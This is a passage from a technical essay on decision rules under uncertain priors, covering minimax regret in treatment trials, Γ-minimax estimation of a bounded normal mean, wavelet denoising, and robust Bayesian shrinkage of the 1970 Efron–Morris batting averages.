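| Total | 1,100 | 649 | 451 | 551 | 549 |

The index is 100 × 0.49 − 1,000 × 0.05 = −1, so the rule chooses treatment 0, even though treatment 1's observed success rate is 0.44 higher, with a standard error of about 0.019. This happens because the index depends on each treatment's number of successes minus its number of failures. That difference can be at most 100 for treatment 1, which has 100 patients, but treatment 0 has 1,000 patients and reaches 100 with a success rate of only 0.55.

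A doctor who held Stoye's least favourable prior would agree with this choice. The two states in that prior are so close that a net two points barely distinguishes them, and after the trial the doctor would give treatment 1 a 48% chance of being better. The prior gives no probability to any state in which a treatment succeeds 99% of the time, so the doctor would have to see the 99 recoveries as an extraordinary coincidence.

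Stoye discusses one least favourable prior, but Lim and Park prove that all of them share this defect. At a saddle point, the prior can give weight only to states in which the rule's regret is highest. The regret of the point-counting rule depends only on the size of the gap between the success rates, and it has a single peak, here at a gap of about 0.023. Every least favourable prior therefore puts all its probability on a gap of exactly that size. Updating cannot move probability to a gap that had none before, so the probability stays there whatever the data, even though the observed gap is more than 20 standard errors away.

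### How often the conflict arises

The example is extreme in one respect. A fair coin would split 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100 with a probability of about one in 10¹⁸⁷. The rule's guarantee is an average over the trials that could happen, so what the rule does in this one has practically no effect on it. Smaller imbalances are common, however, and they cause the same problem in a milder form. Lim and Park rewrite the index as

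I = N₀(ȳ₁ − ȳ₀) + (N₁ − N₀)(ȳ₁ − ½).

The first term has the sign of the observed difference. The second comes from the imbalance and is zero when the groups are the same size or when half the patients on treatment 1 recover. In a trial of 1,000 patients, coin tosses typically produce groups that differ in size by about 30. If most patients recover on either treatment, this imbalance is enough to outweigh an observed difference of one standard error, and sometimes a larger one.

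Lim and Park simulated trials of 1,000 patients and counted how often the minimax-regret rule chose treatment 0 while an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level chose treatment 1. The test chooses treatment 1 only when results at least that favourable would occur less than 5% of the time if it were no better than treatment 0. This conflict is common enough to worry about mainly when success rates are close to 0 or 1. A normal approximation gives a conflict in about 8% of trials when the true success rates are 95% and 97%, and almost none when they are 50% and 52%.

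Lim and Park also looked for the conflict in real data. They used an experiment with 500 Saudi men, published by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott in 2020. Most of the men supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The experimenters told a randomly chosen half the true figure. Each man could then sign his wife up for a job-matching service or take a cash bonus. The information raised the sign-up rate from 23.5% to 32.0%.

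Suppose a policymaker wants to decide separately for each kind of man whether to provide the information. Lim and Park formed 18,291 overlapping subgroups from characteristics such as education, employment and beliefs about other men. One subgroup contains men whose wives had no job, who knew few other participants and who gave low estimates of other men's support. Of the 30 who received the information, 7 signed up, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. The difference is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.041). The points are 22 for the information and 24 against it, so the minimax-regret rule withholds the information. Such uneven groups are not unusual, since coin flips would split 46 people at least this unevenly about one time in twenty.

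Conflicts of this kind are nevertheless rare. They occur in 3 of the 18,291 subgroups at the 5% level and in 21 at the 10% level, and with so many overlapping subgroups some of the significant results must be due to chance. Far more often the test is more cautious than the rule. In 10,304 subgroups the rule provides the information and the 5% test does not. The disagreements with the simplest alternative, choosing whichever option has the higher observed success rate, are more troubling. The minimax-regret rule withholds the information in 994 subgroups where the informed men signed up more often, and provides it in 552 where they signed up less often. Together these are 8.5% of all subgroups.

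### What a restricted set changes

As with the machine, a restriction that keeps the least favourable prior changes nothing. Stoye's prior stays in the set even if the doctor is sure that both success rates lie between 40% and 60%. Requiring each treatment's expected success rate to lie between 10% and 90% does not exclude it either, because under Stoye's prior both are 50%. A useful restriction has to exclude the prior's strange certainty about the gap between the two success rates.

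One way to do this uses beta priors, a standard family of distributions for an unknown success rate. A beta prior has a mean m and a weight n, and it acts like n imaginary earlier patients of whom a share m recovered. After a trial in which s of N real patients recover, the expected success rate is

(nm + s) / (n + N).

Suppose the doctor accepts every pair of independent beta priors whose means lie between 0.1 and 0.9 and whose weights are at most W. The prior in this set that is hardest on treatment 1 gives it a mean of 0.1 and the full weight W, and gives treatment 0 a mean of 0.9 and the full weight W. After the trial, the two expected success rates are

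(0.1W + 99) / (W + 100) for treatment 1 and (0.9W + 550) / (W + 1,000) for treatment 0.

| Largest accepted weight W | Lowest expected success rate, treatment 1 | Highest expected success rate, treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 55.1% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 55.7% |
| 50 | 69.3% | 56.7% |
| 86 | 57.85% | 57.77% |
| 87 | 57.59% | 57.80% |

Setting the two expressions equal gives 0.8W² + 441W − 44,000 = 0, and the positive solution is W ≈ 86.3. Every accepted prior favours treatment 1 after the trial up to a weight of 86, but at 87 some no longer do. The priors at the edge are very strong, equivalent to the doctor having already seen about 77 of 86 patients recover on treatment 0 and about 9 of 86 on treatment 1.

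The doctor therefore chooses the same treatment whether they pick one prior from the set or take the worst case over all of them after seeing the data. The choice is also the same under the before-data criterion, Γ-minimax regret, if each accepted prior has a weight of at least 1, which keeps the set closed. The Γ-minimax regret rule is then a Bayes rule for a weighted average of accepted priors. After this trial every prior in the average favours treatment 1, so the average does too.

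The beta formula also shows how much certainty it takes to choose treatment 0 without a head start for either treatment. Let both priors have a mean of one half and the same weight W. The expected success rate of treatment t then exceeds one half by

Nₜ(ȳₜ − ½) / (W + Nₜ).

For treatment 1 this is 49 / (W + 100), and for treatment 0 it is 50 / (W + 1,000). Treatment 0 has the higher value only if W is more than 44,000. As W grows without limit, the ratio of the denominators approaches 1, and the comparison reduces to 49 against 50, the values of Stoye's index. The point-counting rule suits someone who is almost completely certain that both treatments succeed half the time.

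Requiring the two success rates to be independent matters as much as capping the weights. Suppose the doctor gives each success rate a uniform prior, which has a weight of only 2, but believes that the two rates always add up to 1. A recovery on one treatment is then the same evidence as a failure on the other. The doctor's updated distribution for μ₁ is a beta distribution with mean 550/1,102, slightly below one half, so the doctor again chooses treatment 0. A modeller who fixes the prior for each treatment separately and leaves their dependence open accepts this prior along with the sensible ones. The modeller can easily reject it, since there is no medical reason to think that a drug works better because its rival works worse, but must do so explicitly.

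Allowing every prior also prevents the doctor from learning about one kind of patient from another. Stoye's 2009 paper shows that, unless the prior is restricted in a way that links groups of patients, the minimax-regret rule treats each group as a separate trial. The advice for 63-year-old women would use data only from 63-year-old women. As the doctor records more characteristics, the groups shrink until most contain no trial patients, and the rule stops using the data. Priors that make similar patients respond similarly would let the doctor use the rest of the trial.

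### The case for doing without priors

The economist Charles Manski has argued for more than two decades that medicine should judge treatment rules by their maximum regret. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) accepts that Bayesian decisions are compelling for someone with a credible prior. But after decades of work, Bayesian statisticians still disagree about where credible priors should come from. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, conclude from this disagreement that doctors and regulators commonly have no credible prior.

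Their alternative offers a guarantee that needs no prior. If a rule's maximum regret is at most ε, its expected result is within ε of the best treatment's in every state. The guarantee also helps in choosing a trial's size. With success-or-failure outcomes and coin-toss assignment of N patients, the lowest achievable maximum regret is about 0.17/√N, so 400 patients are enough to bring it down to about 0.0085.

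Manski reports a similar calculation for a melanoma trial that compared lymph node removal with observation. The investigators had enrolled 1,939 patients to meet a conventional standard of statistical power. They regarded a loss of 5 percentage points in survival as clinically meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it, which implies a tolerable regret of 0.05 × 0.17 = 0.0085. Manski and Tetenov calculated that 488 patients would be enough to keep regret to that level, even after counting lymphedema, swelling that the surgery can cause, as a loss of one fifth of a patient's welfare.

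A study of anti-poverty programmes also suggests that a prior can outweigh limited data. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) reanalysed 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes to decide which programmes deserved a follow-up study. It compared a worst-case regret criterion with empirical Bayes, which estimates a common prior from the studies themselves. For programmes with imprecise estimates, empirical Bayes relied mostly on the fitted prior, so further data were unlikely to change its recommendation. The regret criterion favoured more research on many of these programmes because it gave no weight to the other studies.

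This is a reason to choose the weight of a prior carefully, and capping the weight in a set of priors makes that choice explicit. A cap of 86 imaginary patients is harmless in Stoye's example, where 99 of 100 real patients recovered. In a trial with ten patients on each treatment, the same cap would admit priors that count for more than eight times as much as the data.

Manski's argument for small maximum regret does not depend on the point-counting rule. He recommends choosing the treatment with the higher average outcome in the trial, which approximates the minimax-regret rule well in common settings. For 1,100 patients assigned by coin toss, a normal approximation puts this simpler rule's maximum regret less than 0.1% above the lowest possible. A doctor who accepts this slightly higher maximum regret chooses the drug with 99 recoveries in 100. Stoye warns that the two rules differ more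 in small trials and under certain designs, including in their maximum regret.

Lim and Park reach the same simple rule in a different way. They propose that the doctor wait for the data, form a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments and minimise the worst-case regret over that interval. With two treatments and an interval centred on the observed difference, this means choosing the treatment with the higher observed success rate. The interval excludes states that the data have made implausible, so the doctor can avoid the bad choice without a prior over success rates.

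A defender of Stoye's rule could still object to changing course after the trial. Wald judged rules as procedures, and a rule's risk describes only a decision maker who follows it every time. Commitment also has practical value, because a company that runs a trial under a published approval rule knows what results it needs, and a researcher who has registered an analysis in advance cannot search the data for a more flattering one. Lim and Park object that few people would follow the rule after seeing 99 recoveries in 100 unless forced to.

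However, a regulator can commit in advance without using the point-counting rule. It can announce that it will approve the treatment with the higher success rate, or publish a set of priors and the Γ-minimax rule that follows from it. If it expects to override its rule in some cases, it can write those exceptions into the rule beforehand and calculate the maximum regret of the whole procedure.

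## A measurement of a quantity known to lie in an interval

Stoye's least favourable prior gave all its weight to two states. An equally strange prior arises in the simple problem of estimating a quantity with known limits from a single measurement. Suppose a supplier guarantees that its steel rods are within m micrometres of their nominal length. The state θ is one rod's true deviation from that length, so it lies between −m and m. An inspector measures the rod with a gauge whose error is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so the reading X is a draw from N(θ, 1). The inspector then reports an estimate of θ, and the loss is the square of the estimate's error.

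An inspector who ignores the guarantee reports X itself, which has a risk of 1 for every θ. *Comparisons of the Performances of Estimators of a Bounded Normal Mean* (Dou and van Eeden, 2009) compares nine estimates that use the guarantee. The largest reduction in risk they found that holds for every θ in the interval was about 55% for m = 1 and about 80% for m = 0.5.

### Half the probability on each endpoint

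Casella and Strawderman (1981), in *Estimating a Bounded Normal Mean*, found the exact minimax estimate for short intervals. It is the Bayes rule for a prior that gives probability one half to each of θ = m and θ = −m.

To derive it, compare how well the two endpoints explain a reading x. The normal density at x is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2), so the reading multiplies the odds of m against −m by exp(2mx). The odds start out even, so the probability of m becomes e^{mx} / (e^{mx} + e^{−mx}). Under squared error the best estimate is the average of θ after updating, which is

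m (e^{mx} − e^{−mx}) / (e^{mx} + e^{−mx}) = m·tanh(mx).

The estimate is an S-shaped function of the reading and never leaves the interval. With m = 1, a reading of 1 gives an estimate of 0.76 and a reading of 3 gives 0.995.

The estimate and the two-point prior form a saddle point if the estimate's risk is highest at the endpoints. This holds on a short interval because the readings give little information, so the estimate often stays near the middle and its error is largest for a rod at either limit. At m = 1 the risk is 0.39 at the centre and 0.45 at each end, so the guaranteed value is 0.45.

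On a longer interval, even a modest reading moves the estimate close to m or −m, which is a large error if the rod is near its nominal length. The risk at the centre rises to equal the risk at the ends at m ≈ 1.057, a threshold that *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* calls the Casella–Strawderman constant. Beyond it, the lowest expected loss the inspector can achieve is higher under a prior that moves some probability to the centre. For m between 1.4 and 1.6, Casella and Strawderman found minimax estimates based on priors on the two ends and the centre.

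Still longer intervals need more points. The least favourable prior is unique and always has finitely many points, but *Fisher Information and Support Complexity of Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that their number grows faster than linearly in m. There is no general formula for the points, and Montiel Olea and Zubova (2026), in *Approximate Minimax Estimation of a Bounded Normal Mean via Stochastic Mirror Ascent*, search for them numerically. Their algorithm starts with equal weights on a fine grid of values. In each round it computes the Bayes estimate, simulates a reading at each grid value and raises the weights of the values where the estimate did badly. It then averages the weights over all rounds. At m = 3 it takes about 2.3 million rounds and two hours on a personal computer.

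It is hard to imagine an inspector who believes the two-point prior. It implies that every rod is either as long or as short as the guarantee permits, although the supplier is presumably aiming at the nominal length. The inspector doesn't act as if the prior were true of any one rod either, because after a reading of 0 the estimate is 0, which has zero probability under the prior.

### Priors that peak at the centre

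Suppose the inspector accepts only priors that are symmetric about zero and whose density never rises as θ moves away from zero. These include a flat density and a bell shape cut off at the limits, but not the two-point prior.

Every prior in this set is a mixture of uniform distributions on intervals [−u, u], with u between 0 and m. The density never rises away from the centre, so each thin horizontal slice under it is a single strip centred on zero, which corresponds to a uniform distribution. Probability concentrated exactly at zero is the case u = 0.

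A uniform distribution on [−u, u] has variance u²/3. All the strips have mean zero, so the variance of a mixture is the weighted average of their variances. The largest variance in the set is therefore m²/3, which the uniform distribution on the whole interval attains. If the inspector accepts every prior, the largest average of θ² is m², which the two-point prior attains.

This one number determines the worst case of every linear estimate cX. Such an estimate has variance c² and is off by (1 − c)θ on average, so its risk is c² + (1 − c)²θ². Write A for the largest average of θ² over the accepted priors. The worst-case Bayes risk is

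c² + (1 − c)²A.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = A/(1 + A), and the worst case at that c is also A/(1 + A). At m = 1, an inspector who accepts every prior has A = 1, reports X/2 and has a worst case of 0.50. An inspector who accepts only the peaked priors has A = 1/3, reports X/4 and has a worst case of 0.25.

The inspector could drop the requirement of symmetry without raising the worst-case Bayes risk. If an estimate treats positive and negative readings alike, its risk at θ equals its risk at −θ, so an asymmetric prior gives it the same Bayes risk as the average of that prior and its mirror image. *Gamma-minimax results for the class of unimodal priors*, a 1994 paper, studies this larger set of priors.

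Fixing the position of the peak, however, is essential. If the inspector requires a single peak but lets it be anywhere, certainty that θ equals any particular value in the interval is an acceptable prior, so the Γ-minimax estimate is again the minimax one.

### How much a linear estimate gives up

The linear estimates are easy to compute, but the best rule in this problem is not linear. Vladimir Olman and Arkady Shmundak showed in 1985 that on a sufficiently short interval the Γ-minimax estimate over symmetric, single-peaked priors is the Bayes rule for the uniform prior on [−m, m]. Eichenauer-Herrmann (1990), in *A gamma-minimax result for the class of symmetric and unimodal priors*, extended the result beyond normal measurements. For a normal measurement the estimate is

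X − [φ(m − X) − φ(m + X)] / [Φ(m − X) − Φ(−m − X)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution.

The reason is the same as for the two-point prior, with uniform distributions in place of single states. Since every accepted prior is a mixture of uniform distributions, the worst case is the highest average risk over any interval [−u, u]. At m = 1 the risk of this estimate rises from 0.07 at the centre to 0.62 at the ends. The average is therefore highest over the full interval, which is the prior for which the estimate is optimal. These are the figures for m = 1:

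| Estimate | Risk at the centre | Risk at either end | Worst case, every prior | Worst case, peaked priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh(X) | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| X/2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| X/4 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Bayes rule for the uniform prior | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The last two entries in the final column are 0.250 and 0.249 to three decimals, so the inspector loses almost nothing by reporting X/4. The two estimates are close for common readings. After a reading of 1, the exact rule gives 0.28 and the linear rule gives 0.25. After a reading of 2, they give 0.49 and 0.50.

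For other intervals, Vidakovic proved in the doctoral thesis *A study of the properties of computationally simple rules in estimation problems* that the best linear estimate has a worst case at most 7.3% above that of the exact Γ-minimax rule, however long the interval is. When every prior is acceptable, the corresponding limit is 25%, which Donoho, Liu and MacGibbon (1990) showed for a much wider class of problems in *Minimax Risk Over Hyperrectangles, and Implications*. The restriction therefore also makes the simple rule a better substitute for the exact one. The extra computation reduces the worst case more when every prior is allowed. For m from 1 to 4, Montiel Olea and Zubova's estimates then have a worst case 6% to 18% below that of the best linear estimate.

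Linear estimates can fall outside the interval. With m = 1, a reading of X = 5 gives an estimate X/4 = 1.25, but the quantity is known to be at most 1. Truncating the estimate at −m and m reduces the loss whenever this happens and changes nothing otherwise. *A note on the bounded normal mean problem* uses the same step to show that the minimax linear estimate is inadmissible.

The restriction hardly matters on very long intervals. Bickel (1981), in *Minimax Estimation of the Mean of a Normal Distribution*, showed that the least favourable prior among all priors is then close to the density cos²(πθ/2m)/m, and that the minimax risk is about 1 − π²/m². This density is symmetric and has its only peak at the centre, so the inspector who insists on a central peak does not exclude it.

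### Removing noise from a signal

Engineers face this problem thousands of times when they clean a noisy recording. A wavelet transform rewrites the recording as a list of coefficients, each measuring how much the signal varies at one place and scale. Independent normal noise stays independent and normal under the transform. Each noisy coefficient d is then a single measurement of a true coefficient θ, and a limit on the signal's energy confines θ to an interval. The engineer replaces each d with an estimate of θ and reverses the transform.

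*Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage for Signals with Low SNR* (Vimalajeewa, DasGupta and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2022) starts from the observation that the coefficients of most noise-free signals cluster at zero. Its set contains every prior that gives θ = 0 a fixed probability w and distributes the remaining 1 − w symmetrically over [−m, m] in any way. This is an ε-contamination set with ε = 1 − w, in which the favoured prior puts all its probability on θ = 0.

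The set does not require a single peak, so the least favourable prior can put the doubtful part at the ends. On short enough intervals it does, with probability w at 0 and (1 − w)/2 at each of m and −m. With the noise variance scaled to 1, the same calculation as for two points gives the estimate

m·sinh(md) / [cosh(md) + (w / (1 − w))·e^{m²/2}],

which reduces to m·tanh(md) when w = 0. Take w = 0.9 and m = 2.5. A reading of 1 becomes 0.07, a reading of 2 becomes 0.66, and a reading of 4 becomes 2.45. Small readings almost vanish, because they are most likely noise, and large ones nearly survive.

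The three-point prior remains least favourable up to a limit on m that rises with w, from 1.06 at w = 0 to 2.28 at w = 0.5, 2.70 at w = 0.9 and 3.10 at w = 0.99. With w = 0.9 and m = 2.5, the curved rule has a guaranteed value of 0.29, compared with 0.38 for the best linear estimate, for which A is 0.1 × 2.5² = 0.625. The curved rule is clearly worth using here.

The guarantee depends heavily on w. At these values the risk is 0.09 when the true coefficient is 0 but 2.12 when it is 2.5 or −2.5, whereas the untreated reading has a risk of 1 everywhere. If the nonzero coefficients were all 2.5 or −2.5, the rule would do worse than no treatment once fewer than about 55% of coefficients were zero. The rule also cannot be minimax over all priors at these values, although Vimalajeewa and colleagues remark that their rule is.

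Their simulations used nine standard test signals, some smooth and some with jumps or spikes, each sampled at 1,024 points. They scaled the signals to a chosen signal-to-noise ratio, added normal noise and averaged the squared error over 100 repetitions. They compared eight established methods with two versions of the rule, one that plugs in an estimate of the noise variance and one that puts a prior on the variance.

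At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/5, the three-point rules had errors similar to those of the other methods and did better on some signals, mainly smooth ones. They did less well on signals such as "blip", which has a sudden jump. BAMS, a Bayesian method that uses a single prior, was competitive or better in most cases. At a ratio of 3, the three-point rules had an advantage on only a few signals. The study presents the errors in box plots rather than tables, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

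The design weakens the evidence further in two ways. The researchers chose the settings that determine w after running simulations on the same kind of test signals, which favours their rule. Those settings also make m too large for the three-point prior to be least favourable. They put w at 0.989 or more on every scale, and for every such w the prior is least favourable only up to a limit on m that is below 4. The formula for m multiplies the largest absolute value in the noisy recording by at least √2. Noise alone typically makes that value about 3.4 among 1,024 points, so m is about 4.8 or more. The simulations therefore test the Bayes rule for a three-point prior, without the Γ-minimax guarantee.

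### When the true distribution has two peaks

An inspector needs a reason to believe in a central peak, and the best reason is a record of similar cases. Such a record exists for wavelet coefficients, because engineers can transform clean signals and look at the distribution. Knowing how the values arise can also help. A machine set to the nominal length, with many small independent disturbances, should produce deviations that cluster around zero. But if the supplier picks out its most accurate rods to sell at a higher price, the remaining rods have a gap in the middle. Two machines set slightly differently would also produce two peaks.

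An inspector needs to know less to specify a set of peaked priors than to choose one prior from it. *Bayesian Wavelet Shrinkage with Beta Priors* (Sousa, Garcia and Vidakovic, 2019) uses a single prior for each coefficient, which puts a fixed probability at zero and spreads the rest over [−m, m] with a rescaled beta distribution. A parameter a controls how sharply the beta part peaks, and a = 1 makes it uniform. With m = 3 and probability 0.9 at zero, the Bayes risk of the resulting rule falls from 0.189 at a = 1 to 0.041 at a = 10, so an inspector who doesn't know how sharp the peak is can't tell which of these losses to expect.

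If the peak is not there, the inspector's loss can far exceed the guaranteed value. Suppose m = 1 and the rods are all at the two limits. Reporting X/4 then gives an average loss of 0.625 instead of the guaranteed 0.25, while tanh(X) would have given 0.45. Reporting the raw reading would still be worse, with an average loss of 1.

The guarantee can hold even when the prior has two peaks. The expected loss of cX depends on the prior only through the average of θ², so the guarantee for X/4 holds as long as that average is at most 1/3. Rods clustered around 0.5 and −0.5 have an average θ² of about 0.25, which keeps the expected loss below 0.25. The guarantee fails only when the clusters lie further from the centre than about 0.58m. A modeller who is unsure of the prior's shape can restrict the average of θ² directly, and the linear estimate and its guarantee stay the same. If a tenth of the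 rods are at the limits and the rest are spread evenly, the expected loss of X/4 rises only to 0.29.

When m exceeds √3 (about 1.73) and every rod is at a limit, the linear rule for peaked priors is worse than the raw reading. The excess is greatest at m = 3, where the rule is 0.75X. Its expected loss is at most 0.75 under any peaked prior, but 1.125 when every rod is at a limit. The Bayes rule for the uniform prior avoids this. Gatsonis, MacGibbon and Strawderman (1987) proved in *On the estimation of a restricted normal mean* that its risk is lower than that of X throughout the interval, whatever m is. An inspector who has a long interval and some doubt that the prior is peaked therefore has a reason to use the Bayes rule, even though it improves the worst case over peaked priors by at most a few per cent.

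With many rods, the inspector can also test the assumption. The average of X² estimates 1 plus the average of θ², so at m = 1 it should be at most about 1.33 if the deviations peak at the centre, and about 2 if they are all at the limits. With 100 rods the standard error is about 0.19, small enough to tell these two cases apart. With one reading of one rod, the inspector cannot determine the shape of the distribution and can rely only on the record of similar rods and knowledge of the supplier.

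## Batting averages when one prior is mostly trusted

The inspector of rods could justify a prior with a record of similar rods. Sports leagues keep such records for every player, and a small set of batting averages from 1970 has become the standard example of a prior that works well for a group but badly for one of its members.

### Eighteen hitters after 45 at bats

A batting average is a player's hits divided by official at bats. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of it. They included Roberto Clemente, who had hit .400 in those 45 at bats, because a known outstanding hitter would be a hard test for their method.

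Over 45 at bats, a player whose true average is .265, the mean of the group, will typically miss it by about .066 through luck alone. Efron and Morris rescaled the averages so that luck had a variance of 1 for every player, then estimated the variance of luck and ability together at 1.26. Real differences in ability therefore account for only about 0.26. With a normal prior of that variance on ability, the Bayes estimate moves each player 79% of the way (1/1.26) towards the group mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and the method is another case of empirical Bayes.

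Shrinkage cut the total squared error on the rescaled data from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente was one of the other three. He hit .346 over his remaining 367 at bats, so his shrunken estimate of .290 was .056 too low, while his early average had been .054 too high.

A theorem of Charles Stein's guarantees the gain for the group without assuming any prior. With enough unknowns (four or more when the method also estimates the group mean), shrinkage has a lower total expected squared error than the raw averages, whatever the true abilities are. The theorem says nothing about single players. If the method keeps 21% of a player's distance from the mean, and the player's true ability lies d units from it, the risk is

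0.209² + 0.791²d² ≈ 0.04 + 0.63d²,

compared with 1 for the raw average. Shrinkage is worse once d exceeds about 1.24, which corresponds to a true average of about .347, almost exactly what Clemente went on to hit. With a fixed rate of shrinkage, the risk grows without limit. The method of Efron and Morris shrinks less when the readings are more spread out, and they put its largest possible risk for a single player at 4.60.

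### Hodges and Lehmann's cap

Hodges and Lehmann's 1952 proposal suits someone who mostly trusts a prior π₀ but could not bear the consequences if it were badly wrong. The proposal is to choose the rule with the lowest Bayes risk under π₀ among all rules whose risk is at most a cap C in every state. No rule can meet a cap below the minimax value, and a cap above the Bayes rule's largest risk has no effect.

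The operator of the machine that may be faulty thinks the chance of a fault is 5%. Always running the machine has the lowest average loss, 0.50, but loses 10 if the machine is faulty. With a cap of 4, the operator runs every machine that passes the test and a quarter of those that fail. The loss is then 4 on a faulty machine and 0.6 on a sound one, for an average of 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.77.

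The same rules come out of the ε-contamination set, the mixtures (1−ε)π₀ + εq, when q may be any distribution at all. A Bayes risk is linear in the prior, so

r((1−ε)π₀ + εq, δ) = (1−ε) r(π₀, δ) + ε r(q, δ).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is largest when q puts all its probability on the state where δ does worst. The worst case over this ε-contamination set is therefore

(1−ε) r(π₀, δ) + ε max over θ of R(θ, δ).

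Let δ* minimise this sum, and let C be its largest risk. Any rule that respected the cap C and had a lower Bayes risk under π₀ would make the sum smaller, so no such rule exists and δ* also solves Hodges and Lehmann's problem for that cap. Conversely, each cap has a matching ε. Because the decision maker may use lotteries, each further unit reduction in the cap raises the average loss by at least as much as the one before. The rate of increase at a given cap equals ε/(1−ε), which determines ε. For the machine, lowering the cap from 10 to 2 raises the average loss from 0.50 to 0.86, or 0.045 per unit, so ε is about 4.3%.

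| Cap | Rule | Average loss at p = 0.05 | Loss in the worst state | Matching ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Always run | 0.50 | 10 | Below 4.3% |
| 4 | Run all that pass and a quarter of those that fail | 0.77 | 4 | 4.3% |
| 2 | Follow the test | 0.86 | 2 | 4.3% to 59.5% |
| 1.54 | The minimax lottery | 1.54 | 1.54 | Above 59.5% |

Every cap between 2 and 10 corresponds to the same ε, so an operator who starts from ε will in practice jump from always running to following the test. Starting from the cap gives finer control. It also suits an operator who knows what loss the factory can absorb, while ε suits one who knows how often estimates like the 5% have been badly wrong.

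### Limiting how far the estimate moves

Ordinary shrinkage has unlimited risk for an individual batter, so it fails any cap on that risk. Efron and Morris's limited translation estimator fixes this by following the shrunken estimate but never moving more than a chosen distance M from the player's own reading. For a player far from the group mean, the estimate is the reading moved M toward that mean. It has variance 1 and a bias of size M, so the risk levels off at 1 + M².

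These are the figures for a normal prior with variance 0.26 and a fixed M:

| Largest move M | Average risk under the prior | Largest risk | Worst case over the set, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.21 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 1.5 | 0.23 | 3.25 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.47 |
| 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 0 (raw average) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A modeller who doubts the prior by 10% should set M close to 1. This choice loses little of the gain from shrinkage and predicts .328 for Clemente. These rules only approximate Hodges and Lehmann's exact solution, which has no simple formula in this problem.

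Efron and Morris tie M to the spread of the readings and describe each version by the share of the savings it keeps. The 80% version lowers the largest risk for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52. It predicts .351 for Clemente and the 90% version predicts .334, both far better than .290.

Limiting the shrinkage made the prediction worse for Thurman Munson of the New York Yankees. He started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards. Ordinary shrinkage predicted .244, and the limited versions predicted .233 and .218. His error was the largest under every method. The limit improves a prediction when an extreme early average reflects ability, but worsens it when the average reflects luck. Efron and Morris expected it to help Clemente because they knew his record from other years, which the prior for the 18 players left out.

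### Priors with heavy tails

An ordinary Bayesian calculation with a different prior can also limit how far the estimate moves from the reading. For a normal reading X with variance 1, the Bayes estimate is X plus the slope at X of the log density that the prior predicts for readings. With a normal prior, this correction grows in proportion to the distance from the group mean. With a double exponential prior, whose density falls by a constant percentage per unit, it levels off. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are much heavier, it eventually shrinks toward zero, roughly as 2 divided by the distance. The Cauchy prior leaves a real chance of exceptional players, so a reading far from the group mean counts as evidence that the player is exceptional.

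In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Perez (2026) applied both priors to the 1970 data. They gave each the same centre and quartiles as Efron and Morris's normal prior, so only the shape differed. They also fitted versions with a further prior on the centre and scale. They show that a modeller can keep the normal prior and still get the Cauchy estimates by using a loss that penalises errors on exceptional players more heavily.

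The last column of this table is the mean squared error over the 18 players on the ordinary scale of batting averages, multiplied by 1,000:

| Method | Clemente (later .346) | Munson (later .316) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early average | .400 | .178 | 4.18 |
| Group mean for everyone | .265 | .265 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | .290 | .244 | 1.20 |
| Limited translation, 90% of savings | .334 | .233 | 1.07 |
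| Limited translation, 80% of savings | .351 | .218 | 1.39 |
| Double exponential prior | .304 | .237 | 1.19 |
| Cauchy prior | .314 | .238 | 1.14 |
| Cauchy prior, with a prior on its scale | .291 | .249 | 1.11 |

Pericchi and Perez conclude that heavy tails both protect Clemente and reduce the overall error. The evidence for the second claim is thin. The plain Cauchy prior reduces the error for Clemente by twice as much as it reduces the total, and its mean squared error over the other 17 players is about 6% higher than that of ordinary shrinkage. Their model with the lowest error predicts .291 for Clemente, so it hardly protects him. Limited translation at 90%, which their comparison omits, has a lower error than any of their models. All these differences depend on one or two of the 18 players.

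The prediction intervals are better evidence for the Cauchy priors. The 80% interval for Clemente's later average includes the actual value, .346, under the plain Cauchy prior and the two Cauchy versions with a prior on the scale, but not under the other models. The normal prior does slightly better on two standard scores based on predicting left-out data (52.1 against 52.5 on one, where lower is better), but the standard errors are close to 4, so the scores don't distinguish the models.

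### Which contaminations to admit

A single heavy-tailed prior commits the modeller to one way in which the favoured prior might be wrong. The ε-contamination set allows for a range of ways, which depends on the class of q. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, consider three classes: all distributions, symmetric distributions with a single peak, and distributions that leave the whole mixture with a single peak.

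They mainly study choosing, after seeing the data, the prior in the set under which those data were most probable. If q may be any distribution, the method puts all of q's probability on the value that best explains the data. For Clemente with ε = 0.1, updating raises the weight on that value from 10% to 37%, and his predicted average becomes .329. For a player near the group mean such as Don Kessinger, who started with .289, the weight rises only to 12%. The method therefore adapts to conflict between the prior and the data much as a heavy-tailed prior does. But it does so by assigning a prior probability of exactly 10% to Clemente being a .400 hitter, a value taken entirely from his 45 at bats. If q must be symmetric about the group mean with a single peak, the method chooses a wide uniform distribution, and Clemente's predicted average is .304.

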